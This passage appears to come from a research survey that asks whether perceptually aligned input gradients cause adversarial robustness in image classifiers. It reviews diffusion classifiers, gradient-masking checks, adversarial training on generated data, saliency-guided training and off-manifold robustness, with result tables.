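$$\nabla_x z_y=-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big[w_t\,a_t\,J_y^{\top}(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon)\big]$$

where a_t is the factor that scales the clean image in x_t, and J_y contains the derivatives of the network's prediction with respect to the noisy image. Score-based targets use the prediction alone, but the attacker's gradient also depends on J_y. Diffusion training fits the predictions and not their derivatives, and a function can be nearly right while its derivatives are far off. A real diffusion classifier may therefore have worse gradients than the scores that the same model supplies.

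### Generative classifiers that are easy to fool

An early attempt to combine the two kinds of model was the *joint energy-based model* (JEM). Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, kept an ordinary classifier network but read its logits as unnormalised log probabilities of image and label together:

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}{Z}$$

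The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. When the classes are equally common, the gradient of each logit is exactly the model's class-conditional score. Training raises log p(x) + log p(y | x), so the network learns both to generate and to classify images. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that the network was more robust than one trained in the ordinary way, and that its generated images rivalled those of recent generative adversarial networks.

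The generative half of this objective need not affect the classifier's decisions. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes p(x) but not which class scores highest. With the right choice of function, any fragile classifier's p(x) could match the distribution of real images exactly, and the classifier would be just as easy to fool as before.

When Chen and colleagues attacked a JEM on CIFAR-10, it kept 26% accuracy at an L2 bound of 0.5 and 8% at an L-infinity bound of 8/255. Both figures are higher than an ordinary network's, but low for a model that can generate images from its own gradients. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) later added adversarial training to the method and reported better robustness and better images.

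Models that explicitly estimate each class's likelihood have also failed. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained generative classifiers that were robust on MNIST but not at all robust on CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs. They attribute the failure to maximum-likelihood training, and a rough count of bits suggests why. A label for one of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, while a good model of CIFAR-10 uses about three bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values. A model can therefore have an excellent likelihood even if it poorly captures the small amount of information that separates the classes.

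### The diffusion classifier under attack

Chen and colleagues tested their diffusion classifier on only 512 CIFAR-10 images, because attacking it takes a lot of computation. Their comparison included two other models with diffusion-like training. *SBGC* computes log p(x | y) by integrating a model's scores and then applies Bayes' rule. *HybViT* learns p(x) as a diffusion model but predicts labels with an ordinary classification output.

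The table also covers defences that clean an image before classifying it. Nie and colleagues' *DiffPure* (2022) adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to a conventional network. Chen and colleagues' *likelihood maximisation* takes five gradient steps that make the image more probable under the diffusion model, changing no colour value by more than 8/255. The last column shows results against StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

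| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC | 95.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HybViT | 95.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| JEM | 92.90 | 8.20 | 26.37 | 0.05 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 76.95 | 93.55 |
| DiffPure, less noise | 90.97 | 44.53 | 72.65 | 12.89 |
| Likelihood maximisation, conventional network | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| Likelihood maximisation, diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
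| Adversarial training on generated images, L-infinity | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| Adversarial training on generated images, L2 | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 |

The row for the plain diffusion classifier is the one relevant to gradient alignment. This classifier never trained on attacked images, and it is much more robust than the networks that only imitate its gradients. The ResNet-18 that Ganz and colleagues trained with score-based gradients had 55% accuracy under L2 attacks and 24% under L-infinity attacks, on the full test set. Much of the difference is in clean accuracy, which was 79% for the ResNet-18. Under L2 attack, the diffusion classifier keeps 82% of its clean accuracy and the ResNet-18 keeps 71%. Under L-infinity attack, the shares are 38% and 31%. Both are much weaker against L-infinity attacks than L2 attacks, so imperfect imitation may not explain this weakness of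 score-based gradients.

SBGC makes it hard to attribute this robustness to meaningful gradients. With exact models, SBGC and the diffusion classifier would compute the same likelihoods and have the same gradients, yet the diffusion classifier has considerable robustness and SBGC has none. They differ in how they estimate the likelihood. The diffusion classifier averages prediction errors over noisy copies of the image, much as randomized smoothing averages a classifier's outputs, and this may smooth away the directions that an attacker would use. Using fewer noise levels hardly changed its clean accuracy but greatly reduced its robust accuracy. That fits the smoothing explanation, although Chen and colleagues say that the prediction error tracks the likelihood less closely when fewer levels are used. Drawing more noise samples at each level didn't help.

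Chen and colleagues also derived the classifier that results if the diffusion model fits a set of images perfectly. Each class's logit depends on a weighted average of the differences between the input and the images of that class, so the classifier roughly chooses the class with the closest images. It had 100% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But they define the perfect model as one that fits both the training images and the *test* images. An L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 1.7, while unrelated images are typically about 20 apart. The attacked image therefore stays closest to its own original, which the model has stored with the right label. The result shows that the construction is sound, but provides almost no evidence about new images.

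Chen and colleagues emphasise that likelihood maximisation, which cleans the image before classification, raises L-infinity accuracy from 36% to 76%. The same step gives a conventional network 72%, so most of that robustness does not require a generative classifier. The step uses the unconditional score, which contains no information about how classes differ. It moves the image toward realistic ones, which helps any classifier applied afterward. The 76% is therefore poor evidence that class-specific gradients make a classifier robust.

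The StAdv column should also be read with caution. The diffusion classifier's accuracy under this attack equals its clean accuracy, so the attack apparently failed on every image. With likelihood maximisation, it succeeded on about two images. Either these classifiers are extraordinarily stable when pixels move, or the attack did not work properly on them. Increasing the attack's strength until it succeeded would help show which.

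### Randomness and long computations

Defences that use diffusion models are unusually prone to gradient masking. Many draw fresh random noise each time they run, so following a gradient computed in one run may not increase the loss in the next. They also apply a large network many times in sequence, and storing everything needed for an exact gradient can take more memory than a graphics processor has, so the attacker may have to use an approximate one.

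Both problems have standard remedies. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws before each attack step. *Gradient checkpointing* saves memory by recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass. If a step in the classifier's computation is too hard to differentiate, *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) runs it normally but replaces its derivative with that of a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged.

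DiffPure shows how large the effect can be. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% in its original evaluation and 45.83% in a later one. Chen and colleagues got a similar drop, from 71.29% to 44.53%, using exact gradients, ten random draws per step and a larger step size. They noticed that the attacked images still looked like the right class after purification, but enough of the perturbation remained to fool the conventional network that classified them.

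Their checks on their own method are more reassuring for the plain diffusion classifier than for likelihood maximisation. When they computed each model's gradient ten times per image, the diffusion classifier's gradients had an average cosine similarity of about 0.98, while DiffPure's were more than 640 times as random by their measure. AutoAttack can also differentiate the plain classifier directly.

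Likelihood maximisation contains gradient steps, so attacking it exactly requires second derivatives. Chen and colleagues had enough memory to do this only for a version with one step instead of five. On that version, accuracy was 69.5% under the exact attack and 69.9% under BPDA, and they conclude that BPDA is strong enough. They also tried an attack that makes images the cleaning step would tend to leave unchanged, but it was weaker than BPDA. Neither test rules out gradient masking in the five-step version. The design also contains a warning sign, because estimating each cleaning step from one random noise level, instead of all of them, greatly improved robustness, and Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the added randomness.

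No other group appears to have published a re-test of the method. The amount of computation it needs is an obvious obstacle. A basic diffusion classifier runs its network once for every combination of class and noise level, so ten classes and 1,000 levels require 10,000 runs per image. Chen and colleagues modified the network to handle all classes at once, but *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purification method, reports that their full defence still needs several hundred times as much computation as that method. A follow-up from Chen's group, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), turned to mathematical guarantees, which masking cannot inflate because they hold against every attack within the bound.

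A design that needs less compute is to train a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports that such classifiers have good robustness without adversarial training. However, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* finds that this approach relies heavily on random noise at test time and loses much of its robust accuracy under EOT. With the noise fixed, classifiers on such features resisted small perturbations better than ordinary networks did, but they were not competitive with adversarially trained ones.

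### Training a classifier's gradient by score matching

Between imitating scores and classifying with a diffusion model, there is a third possibility, which researchers developed for generating images. An unconditional diffusion model can produce pictures of a chosen class if one adds a classifier's gradient to its score at each step. An ordinary classifier's gradient is a poor guide for this. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, therefore trained the classifier's gradient directly. Alongside the cross-entropy, they minimised

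$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_t)+\nabla\log p(x_t)-\nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_0)\Big\|^2$$

The middle term comes from the unconditional diffusion model, and the last is the scaled direction from the noisy image x_t to the clean image x₀. Averaged over the clean images that could have produced x_t, this scaled direction equals the class-conditional score. The best possible classifier gradient is therefore again the class-conditional score minus the unconditional one.

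This loss avoids two weaknesses of the cosine loss that Ganz and colleagues used. It fixes the gradient's length as well as its direction, so if the gradient for every class matches its target, the differences between those gradients match too. It also applies at noisy images around the training images, not only at the training images themselves. Chao and colleagues judged their classifier by the pictures it helped to generate, so their results don't show whether it is adversarially robust. Running AutoAttack on both their classifier and one trained on the same noisy images without the gradient term would test the score-matching idea better than any experiment described so far.

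### Adversarial training on generated images

The most successful use of diffusion models in this field is to supply adversarial training with millions of extra labelled images, which is unrelated to the models' gradients. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) established the method. Its diffusion models need no real images beyond the normal training set.

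*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* collects CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack with an L-infinity perturbation limit of 8/255. A mid-sized convolutional network trained adversarially without generated images had 55.3% robust accuracy. A similar network reached 63.4% with one million generated images and 67.3% with 20 million, though it also trained for longer. A larger network reached 70.7% with 50 million.

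In the same paper, aligning a classifier's internal features on attacked images with a diffusion model's features raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% without generated images, and from 71.3% to 72.0% for a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images. On ImageNet at 4/255, it raised a convolutional network's robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%. In a control experiment, aligning with features from a network of the same design trained to *classify* noisy images gave 62.6% robust accuracy, compared with 64.1% for diffusion features and 63.4% for no alignment. The benefit therefore comes from something about learning to generate images rather than from exposure to noise.

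These networks are also far from generative models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* starts from random noise and follows a classifier's gradient until the classifier is at least 90% confident of a chosen class. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, trained with 50 million generated images, this gave recognisable horses, dogs and deer, but the samples for most other classes looked like noise. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, no class gave a recognisable picture. Many robust networks do pass the easier test of altering a photograph. Still, a classifier can be about twice as robust to L-infinity attacks as the plain diffusion classifier even though its gradients are much worse at generating images.

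### The best robust accuracies in late 2026

On CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255, RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of 73.71%, achieved by a very large convolutional network trained adversarially with 300 million generated images. A variant called *MeanSparse* scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. It adds an operator that removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average, which partly masks gradients. Under BPDA, its accuracy falls to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's. The same happens on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%.

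This matters because MeanSparse also holds the other two records. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 87.28% on CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5 and 62.12% on ImageNet at L-infinity 4/255, both under AutoAttack alone. *MeanSparse* (2024) gives the ImageNet record before the operator as 59.56%, which is the safer figure. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and no later work appears to have beaten these numbers under the same rules. Chen and colleagues' 75.67% is nominally higher than the CIFAR-10 L-infinity record, but it comes from 512 images and has a sampling error of about two points. RobustBench also excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them.

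The table sets the leading figures beside the best results from supervising gradient direction and from penalising gradient size, all in per cent.

| Threat model | Leading model | Supervised direction | Norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.7 | 24.0 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.3 (AutoAttack only) | 61.0 | – |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.6 to 62.1 | 35.0 | 51.6 |

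Part of the gap comes from scale, since nobody has trained a network with supervised gradients on hundreds of millions of images. The leading L2 model also loses little clean accuracy. It classifies 95.5% of clean images correctly, about the same as the ordinary network Bunzel matched most closely to it, whereas score-based gradients lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 15 points.

The norm penalty comes closest to the leading models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-measured a Swin-B by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images and found 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Judging by its scores, this is probably the norm-penalised network. It was more robust than nine of the 16 other RobustBench models compared, including an adversarially trained Swin-B that scored 38.8%.

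## Aligned gradients without robustness

The most robust networks owe little of their robustness to perceptually aligned gradients. A classifier that has such gradients but that an attacker can still fool would be a more direct test of whether alignment causes robustness. Researchers have reported several candidates, but they measured alignment in different ways, so each case counts against the causal claim only under some definitions of alignment.

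### Adversarial training with a small epsilon

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with four L-infinity bounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent under ten-step PGD.

| Bound used in training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
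| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

The gradients resembled the image at every training bound, even 1/255. An attack with a bound of 32/255 often made an image look like another class, turning a cat into a dog or a truck into a car. With the ordinary network, the images only became noisier. So a network can pass the generative test when judged by eye, lose no clean accuracy and still have less than 5% accuracy at the standard bound.

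Whether this counts as alignment without robustness depends on epsilon, the size of the attack. The network trained with a bound of 1/255 kept 34% accuracy against attacks of 4/255, where the ordinary network had almost none. Aggarwal and colleagues describe such networks as "not so robust", while Ganz and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that *robust* models have aligned gradients even when the training bound is low. Both descriptions are fair. In the linear case, the distance to the boundary grows in proportion to the cosine between the gradient and a meaningful direction, but people looking at images of the gradients mostly judge them as either aligned or not. A network's gradients can therefore look aligned well before the distance reaches 8/255.

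Aggarwal and colleagues measured alignment in the highlighting sense on photographs of birds. They used each network's heat map to draw a box around the bird, and counted a success if the overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. An ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 60.4% of images. The most weakly adversarially trained network reached 77.9%, and two trained with larger perturbation bounds reached 74.6% and 69.9%. Aggarwal and colleagues report no robust accuracies for these networks, but larger bounds normally bring more robustness, so among the adversarially trained networks, highlighting probably got worse as robustness increased.

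These networks show that visible alignment is a poor guide to how robust a network is. They can't show what effect alignment has when it comes first, because adversarial training produced both alignment and robustness in all of them.

### Training that tidies saliency maps

*Saliency-guided training*, a method from 2021, aims at cleaner explanations. At each step, it finds the pixels with the smallest gradients, replaces them with random values to make a masked image x̃, and minimises

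$$L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the two images differ. The network learns to ignore pixels it already treated as unimportant, and its saliency maps become sparser and less noisy. No term in the loss rewards gradients that point toward features of a class.

A rough calculation suggests that this should give little protection against attacks. If gradient values follow a normal distribution, the half of the pixels with the smallest absolute values accounts for only 20% of the gradient's L1 norm and 7% of its squared L2 norm. Setting the gradient to zero on those pixels, and changing nothing else, would increase the linearised distance to the boundary by about 26% for an L-infinity attacker and 4% for an L2 attacker. The random pixel values might also add some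 robustness, as other kinds of training noise do.

The two studies that measured the effect found opposite results. Karkehabadi (2023), in *Does Saliency-Based Training Bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, masked half of the pixels and found lower accuracy under FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack than with ordinary training, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy barely changed (98.8% against 99.3% on MNIST, and 82.2% against 82.8% on CIFAR-10). Karkehabadi suggests that the training concentrates large gradients on the main object, which gives gradient-based attacks a better target. The paper reports robust accuracy only as curves, so the size of the drop is hard to judge.

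Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, report large gains instead. On MNIST, masking 30% of the pixels raised accuracy from 27.9% to 51.8% under FGSM at an L-infinity bound of 0.25, and masking half raised it to 44.3%. On CIFAR-10, masking 10% or 20% of the pixels raised accuracy by more than 20 points under FGSM at 0.025. They also combined the method with adversarial training by masking adversarial images and matching the predictions to those for the clean originals.

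The MNIST results under PGD at 0.2 call for caution because the adversarially trained baseline did worse than the ordinary network, which should not happen. The baseline had 8.3% accuracy, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary network, 49.1% for the saliency-guided one and 55.7% for the combined method. The baseline was trained on one-step FGSM images and may have collapsed through catastrophic overfitting, so it is a poor guide to how the other methods compare with a working defence.

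Different masking rates might explain why the two studies disagree on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST, where both masked half of the pixels, though with different networks. Both relied on attacks that follow the loss gradient. A gain of 20 or 30 points could shrink greatly under AutoAttack, as JARN's did, while a loss under weak attacks would probably remain. It is therefore still unclear whether saliency-guided training makes a network robust. Such training also tests only where a gradient is large. The network whose saliency maps resembled the image while the gradient's sign flipped between neighbouring pixels is a clearer example of that kind of alignment failing to bring robustness.

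### Segmentation masks as imitation attacks

Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, report that object outlines, which some datasets already include, can make a network more robust. Their method uses the outlines as perturbations of the training images and places no constraint on gradients, so it does not test whether training for aligned gradients yields robustness.

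A map s replaces the gradient of the correct class's logit. In the simplest version, s is +1 inside the object's outline or bounding box and −1 outside it. Each colour value of a training image shifts by 8/255, either in a random direction or in the direction of −s, and the random share shrinks as training proceeds. By the end, the network is trained mostly on images with a slightly darkened object and a slightly brightened background.

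The table gives percentage accuracy under five-step PGD. The maps came from bounding boxes for Tiny ImageNet and from segmentation masks for a dataset of 17 kinds of flower.

| Training | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 2/255 | Flowers, 1/255 | Flowers, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.04 | 0.40 | 63.20 | 34.20 |
| Random noise | 9.45 | 2.32 | 64.56 | 36.20 |
| Boxes or masks | 9.79 | 2.46 | 66.17 | 38.93 |
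| Adversarial | 18.91 | 14.34 | 72.38 | 70.30 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the noise control accounts for almost the whole effect. The boxes added a third of a percentage point at 1/255 and less at 2/255. The flower masks, which follow the object more closely, added between 1.6 and 2.7 points, but the result was still far short of adversarial training at 3/255.

Because CIFAR-10 has no masks, Mangla and colleagues used maps from teacher networks. They produced some of these with *guided backpropagation*, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive influences on the class score, which makes the pictures cleaner. Training with guided backpropagation maps from an ordinary ResNet-10 reduced accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 from 47.7% with no defence to 10.9%. Training with maps from an adversarially trained ResNet-10 raised it to 63.3%, two points higher than with noise alone.

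Mangla and colleagues conclude that better saliency maps give more robust students. One comparison on CIFAR-100 is evidence against the objection that students only inherit a teacher's robustness. With SmoothGrad maps, student accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255 was 39.2% for an ordinary teacher and 40.0% for a robust one, compared with 33.2% for noise. But moving an image against a teacher's gradient is close to a one-step attack on that teacher, so the students train on something like transferred adversarial examples. A fair test of alignment must exclude these. The masks avoid this problem, but their effect was small. Mangla and colleagues also did not check whether the students' own gradients became aligned, so the gains are not evidence that alignment causes robustness.

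### Explanations made to order

The construction by Anders and colleagues and the function added to all logits both change a network's gradients without changing its predictions on the data. But the shared function doesn't change the differences between logits, so a defender of the causal claim could reply that the gradients of those differences were the ones to align.

A small construction answers that reply. Take the fragile score x₁ + 10x₂ from earlier, where the classes are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the score is the difference between two logits. Replace it with

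$$\tilde f(x)=x_1+10x_2-0.1\,\sin(100x_2)$$

The new score differs from the old one by at most 0.1 anywhere, and not at all on the line x₂ = 0. Its gradient at (1, 0) is (1, 0), because the slope of the sine term cancels the 10. At both data points, the gradient of the logit difference now points exactly along the line joining the two classes. But the weakness remains, because moving from (1, 0) to (1, −0.1) changes the decision. The original score is exactly zero at (1, −0.1), so the same move already reached the decision boundary before the change.

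This uses the same kind of small, fast wave that Srinivas and Fleuret described for the loss. Adding such waves in pixel space around any finite set of images can give a fragile network aligned gradients at every training image, or give a robust network noisy ones, with almost no change to the network's output.

According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation of their gradients because adversarial training uses those gradients to compute its attacks. This is plausible for the loss gradient but does not hold for the gradient of a single logit, since adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient without affecting the attack.

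Deliberate manipulation shows that aligned gradients don't logically guarantee robustness, but it is weaker evidence about what training does in practice. To match target gradients this way, a network would have to learn a suitable wave around each training image, and these waves would not help it match the targets on new images. A simpler solution is to remove the sensitivity to x₂ altogether, which makes the network robust. Experiments that supervise gradients depend on training finding solutions of this kind. The pointwise manipulation would also usually fail a generative test, because following the gradient for many steps leads away from the points where the gradients were aligned.

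### Resemblance to human vision

"Perceptual" alignment might also mean that a network sees as people do. If this made networks robust, those that score well on tests of human likeness should withstand attacks better. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 ImageNet models on 106 benchmarks from the Brain-Score library. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and others compare its answers with those of people. A third group, which the paper calls engineering benchmarks, tests recognition of distorted or unusual images.

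They measured robustness with AutoAttack at L-infinity bounds of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, small enough for ordinary networks to differ in robust accuracy. Average neural similarity explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy, and average engineering performance at most 27%. Average behavioural similarity explained 7% at the smallest bound and had no significant relation to robustness at the larger ones, where many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy.

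A few benchmarks did much better, most of them about shape and texture. Several use pictures that combine the outline of one class with the surface texture of another, and networks that classified these by shape tended to be more robust. This fits the edge-like gradients of robust networks, but the pattern was found after the fact among many benchmarks, so it should be tested separately.

Hoak and colleagues also had to discard seven networks whose first layer is modeled on the primary visual cortex, because altered or masked gradients kept AutoAttack from running on them. The researchers suspect that earlier reports overestimated the robustness of this design.

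Among networks that are already robust, greater robustness does not seem to increase agreement with people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared 17 such networks with human judgements of 1,008 images. All of them agreed with people more than chance, but less than people agreed with one another. The six rank correlations between robustness and agreement ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With 17 networks, a single correlation must be nearly 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

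Both comparisons are evidence against the broad idea that human-like vision and robustness are the same property. Neither examined input gradients, though, and a network can classify images much as people do and still have gradients that look like noise.

### Gradients along a learned image manifold

Research on privacy has produced a training method that comes closer to the question. A *model inversion attack* tries to reconstruct recognisable examples of a class, such as one person's face, from a trained classifier. Modern versions search among the outputs of an image generator, which form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, pointed out that such an attack can use only the part of a gradient that lies along this surface. They proposed that classifiers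 whose gradients lie closer to it leak more. Their alignment score for a gradient g is

$$\mathrm{AS}(g)=\frac{\|P_x\,g\|}{\|g\|}$$

where P_x projects onto the directions in which one can move from x while staying on the manifold. A gradient entirely along the manifold scores 1, and a random one scores about √(k/d) if the manifold has k dimensions and the image has d colour values. Ordinary face classifiers scored only slightly above random.

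To test the idea, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned face classifiers with a term that rewards a high score. They estimated the manifold from the decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion and trained on small pictures of 100 people. Facial features became visible in the gradients. The table compares an ordinary network with three fine-tuned ones.

| Network | Alignment score | Test accuracy, % | Inversion success, % |
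|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53 | 77.92 |
| A | 0.253 | 94.92 | 79.68 |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75 | 80.76 |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80 | 69.72 |

Leakage rose slightly with alignment, then fell when accuracy had dropped by almost five points. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks. No one has shown whether the networks are robust, so they cannot be used as an example of alignment without robustness.

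The training term also gives a reason to doubt that robustness would follow. To save computation, Peng and colleagues applied it once to the sum of all the logit gradients instead of separately to each. The term therefore acts only on the average logit gradient ḡ, which has no effect on decisions. Suppose the manifold runs along the first coordinate and two logits have gradients (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). Each gradient scores only about 0.1, but their sum, (0.2, 0), scores a perfect 1, even though their difference, (0, 2), lies entirely off the manifold. This example also contradicts the inequality that Peng and colleagues use to justify the shortcut, which states that the score of the sum cannot exceed the average of the separate scores when all the gradients have equal length.

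Leakage could still rise, because the inversion attack works mainly by raising one logit, and the gradient of one logit includes ḡ. So the result is compatible with a change that does not improve robustness. Running AutoAttack on these networks would be informative mainly if the training term acted on differences between logits.

### Readable gradients in 48 face classifiers

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* applies the same alignment score to a larger collection of face classifiers and adds AutoAttack results. The 48 networks cover 12 training methods, two architectures and two datasets. Most of the methods are defences against model inversion. The paper reports that more robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients, but its regressions predict leakage rather than alignment.

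Calculated from its tables, the missing correlation between alignment score and robust accuracy at an L-infinity bound of 0.0025 (less than 1/255) is 0.89 across all 48 networks. Adversarial training accounts for much of this, because the eight adversarially trained networks score far higher on both measures. Among the other 40, which were not trained for either property, the correlation is still a substantial 0.64, though differences in clean accuracy may contribute to it.

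Individual networks depart widely from the trend. These five come from FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity faces, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Architecture | Training | Alignment score | Clean | 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ordinary | 0.144 | 94.3 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-152 | negative label smoothing | 0.216 | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-152 | adversarial, bound 0.01 | 0.420 | 92.8 | 89.1 |
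| DenseNet-169 | ordinary | 0.220 | 94.7 | 24.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | last-stage skip connection removed | 0.217 | 73.2 | 0.2 |

*Negative label smoothing* deliberately makes a network overconfident to make inversion attacks harder. Its gradients visibly traced the eyes, nose and mouth, and its score was 50% higher than the ordinary network's. It was hardly more robust than the ordinary network at a bound of 0.0025, and it was less robust at 0.0005, with 78.4% against the ordinary network's 85.3%. The two DenseNets have almost identical scores, but one withstands the attack on a quarter of images and the other on almost none. The second also makes many more mistakes on clean images, but this explains only part of the hundredfold difference.

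These are the best examples of readable gradients with little robustness that have an AutoAttack result. However, the score is a limited measure of perceptual alignment because it comes from gradients at the generator's reconstructions during an attack, not at real photographs. A gradient can also score well by pointing in any direction the generator can follow, including a change of lighting or pose unrelated to the person's identity.

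### Which causal claims survive

A classifier can have large gradients on the right parts of an image, such as a face or an outline, and still have almost no resistance to small perturbations. Well-directed gradients at the data points also do not guarantee robustness without assumptions about how the network acquired them, even if they are the gradients of logit differences. Any sufficient condition must constrain how the classifier behaves between and around those points.

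Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks that pass the generative test when judged by eye but are not robust at the usual benchmark bounds, so passing the test does not guarantee that level of robustness. More alignment could still bring more robustness, starting with very small perturbations.

Ganz and colleagues need only a narrower claim than any of these, that ordinary training toward signed, class-specific target gradients usually produces a network more robust than an undefended one. None of the cases here contradicts that claim, because none is a network that was trained for such gradients and turned out not to be robust. A strong counterexample would be a network that passes the generative test but has almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255. SBGC, the score-based generative classifier that lost all its accuracy under attack, is a natural candidate, but its gradients would first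 have to be shown to pass that test.

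## Whether a third property produces both

Training a network's gradients to match meaningful targets tends to make the network more robust, but it may do so by changing a third property that produces both the robustness and the recognisable gradients. The most developed candidate is off-manifold robustness, which Srinivas and colleagues proposed to explain why robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients.

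### Off-manifold robustness

Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all pixel combinations. At an image x, let P_x be the projection onto the directions that stay on this surface. Random noise u then has an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, u_off. Srinivas and colleagues measure how much of a model's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part:

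$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}$$

A model is relatively off-manifold robust if ρ is small. Their main theorem states that as the noise shrinks to zero, ρ becomes

$$\rho=\frac{\|\nabla f-P_x\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

which is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. The proof needs only a first-order approximation, in which small noise changes f by the product of the gradient and the noise. A model therefore ignores small off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

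If an "aligned" gradient is one that lies along the data manifold, then off-manifold robustness and alignment are the same quantity measured in two ways, and neither can cause the other. The off-manifold account explains something only if on-manifold gradients also look meaningful to people and robust training produces such gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a *signal*, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a *distractor*, such as a background unrelated to the class. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradients are zero on the distractor, and they hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to humans if and only if they are zero there. They acknowledge that some datasets can't be divided this way. When the classes are many and varied, for example, the background may be evidence of the class.

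Their explanation of why training produces on-manifold gradients is simple. A gradient-norm penalty splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2=\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

A classifier has to respond to differences between real images, so the classification loss limits how far training can reduce on-manifold sensitivity. Fitting the training data doesn't require off-manifold sensitivity, so training can remove it with little increase in the classification loss. In a linear model that minimises squared error with a penalty on its weights, the weights are a combination of the training images and therefore have no off-manifold component. Srinivas and colleagues have no comparable proof for deep networks.

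### Weak, moderate and excessive robustness

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using four methods, varying the strength of each: a gradient-norm penalty, random noise on the images, a penalty on output changes under noise, and adversarial training. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. They then compared how much the outputs changed under on-manifold and off-manifold noise of equal length.

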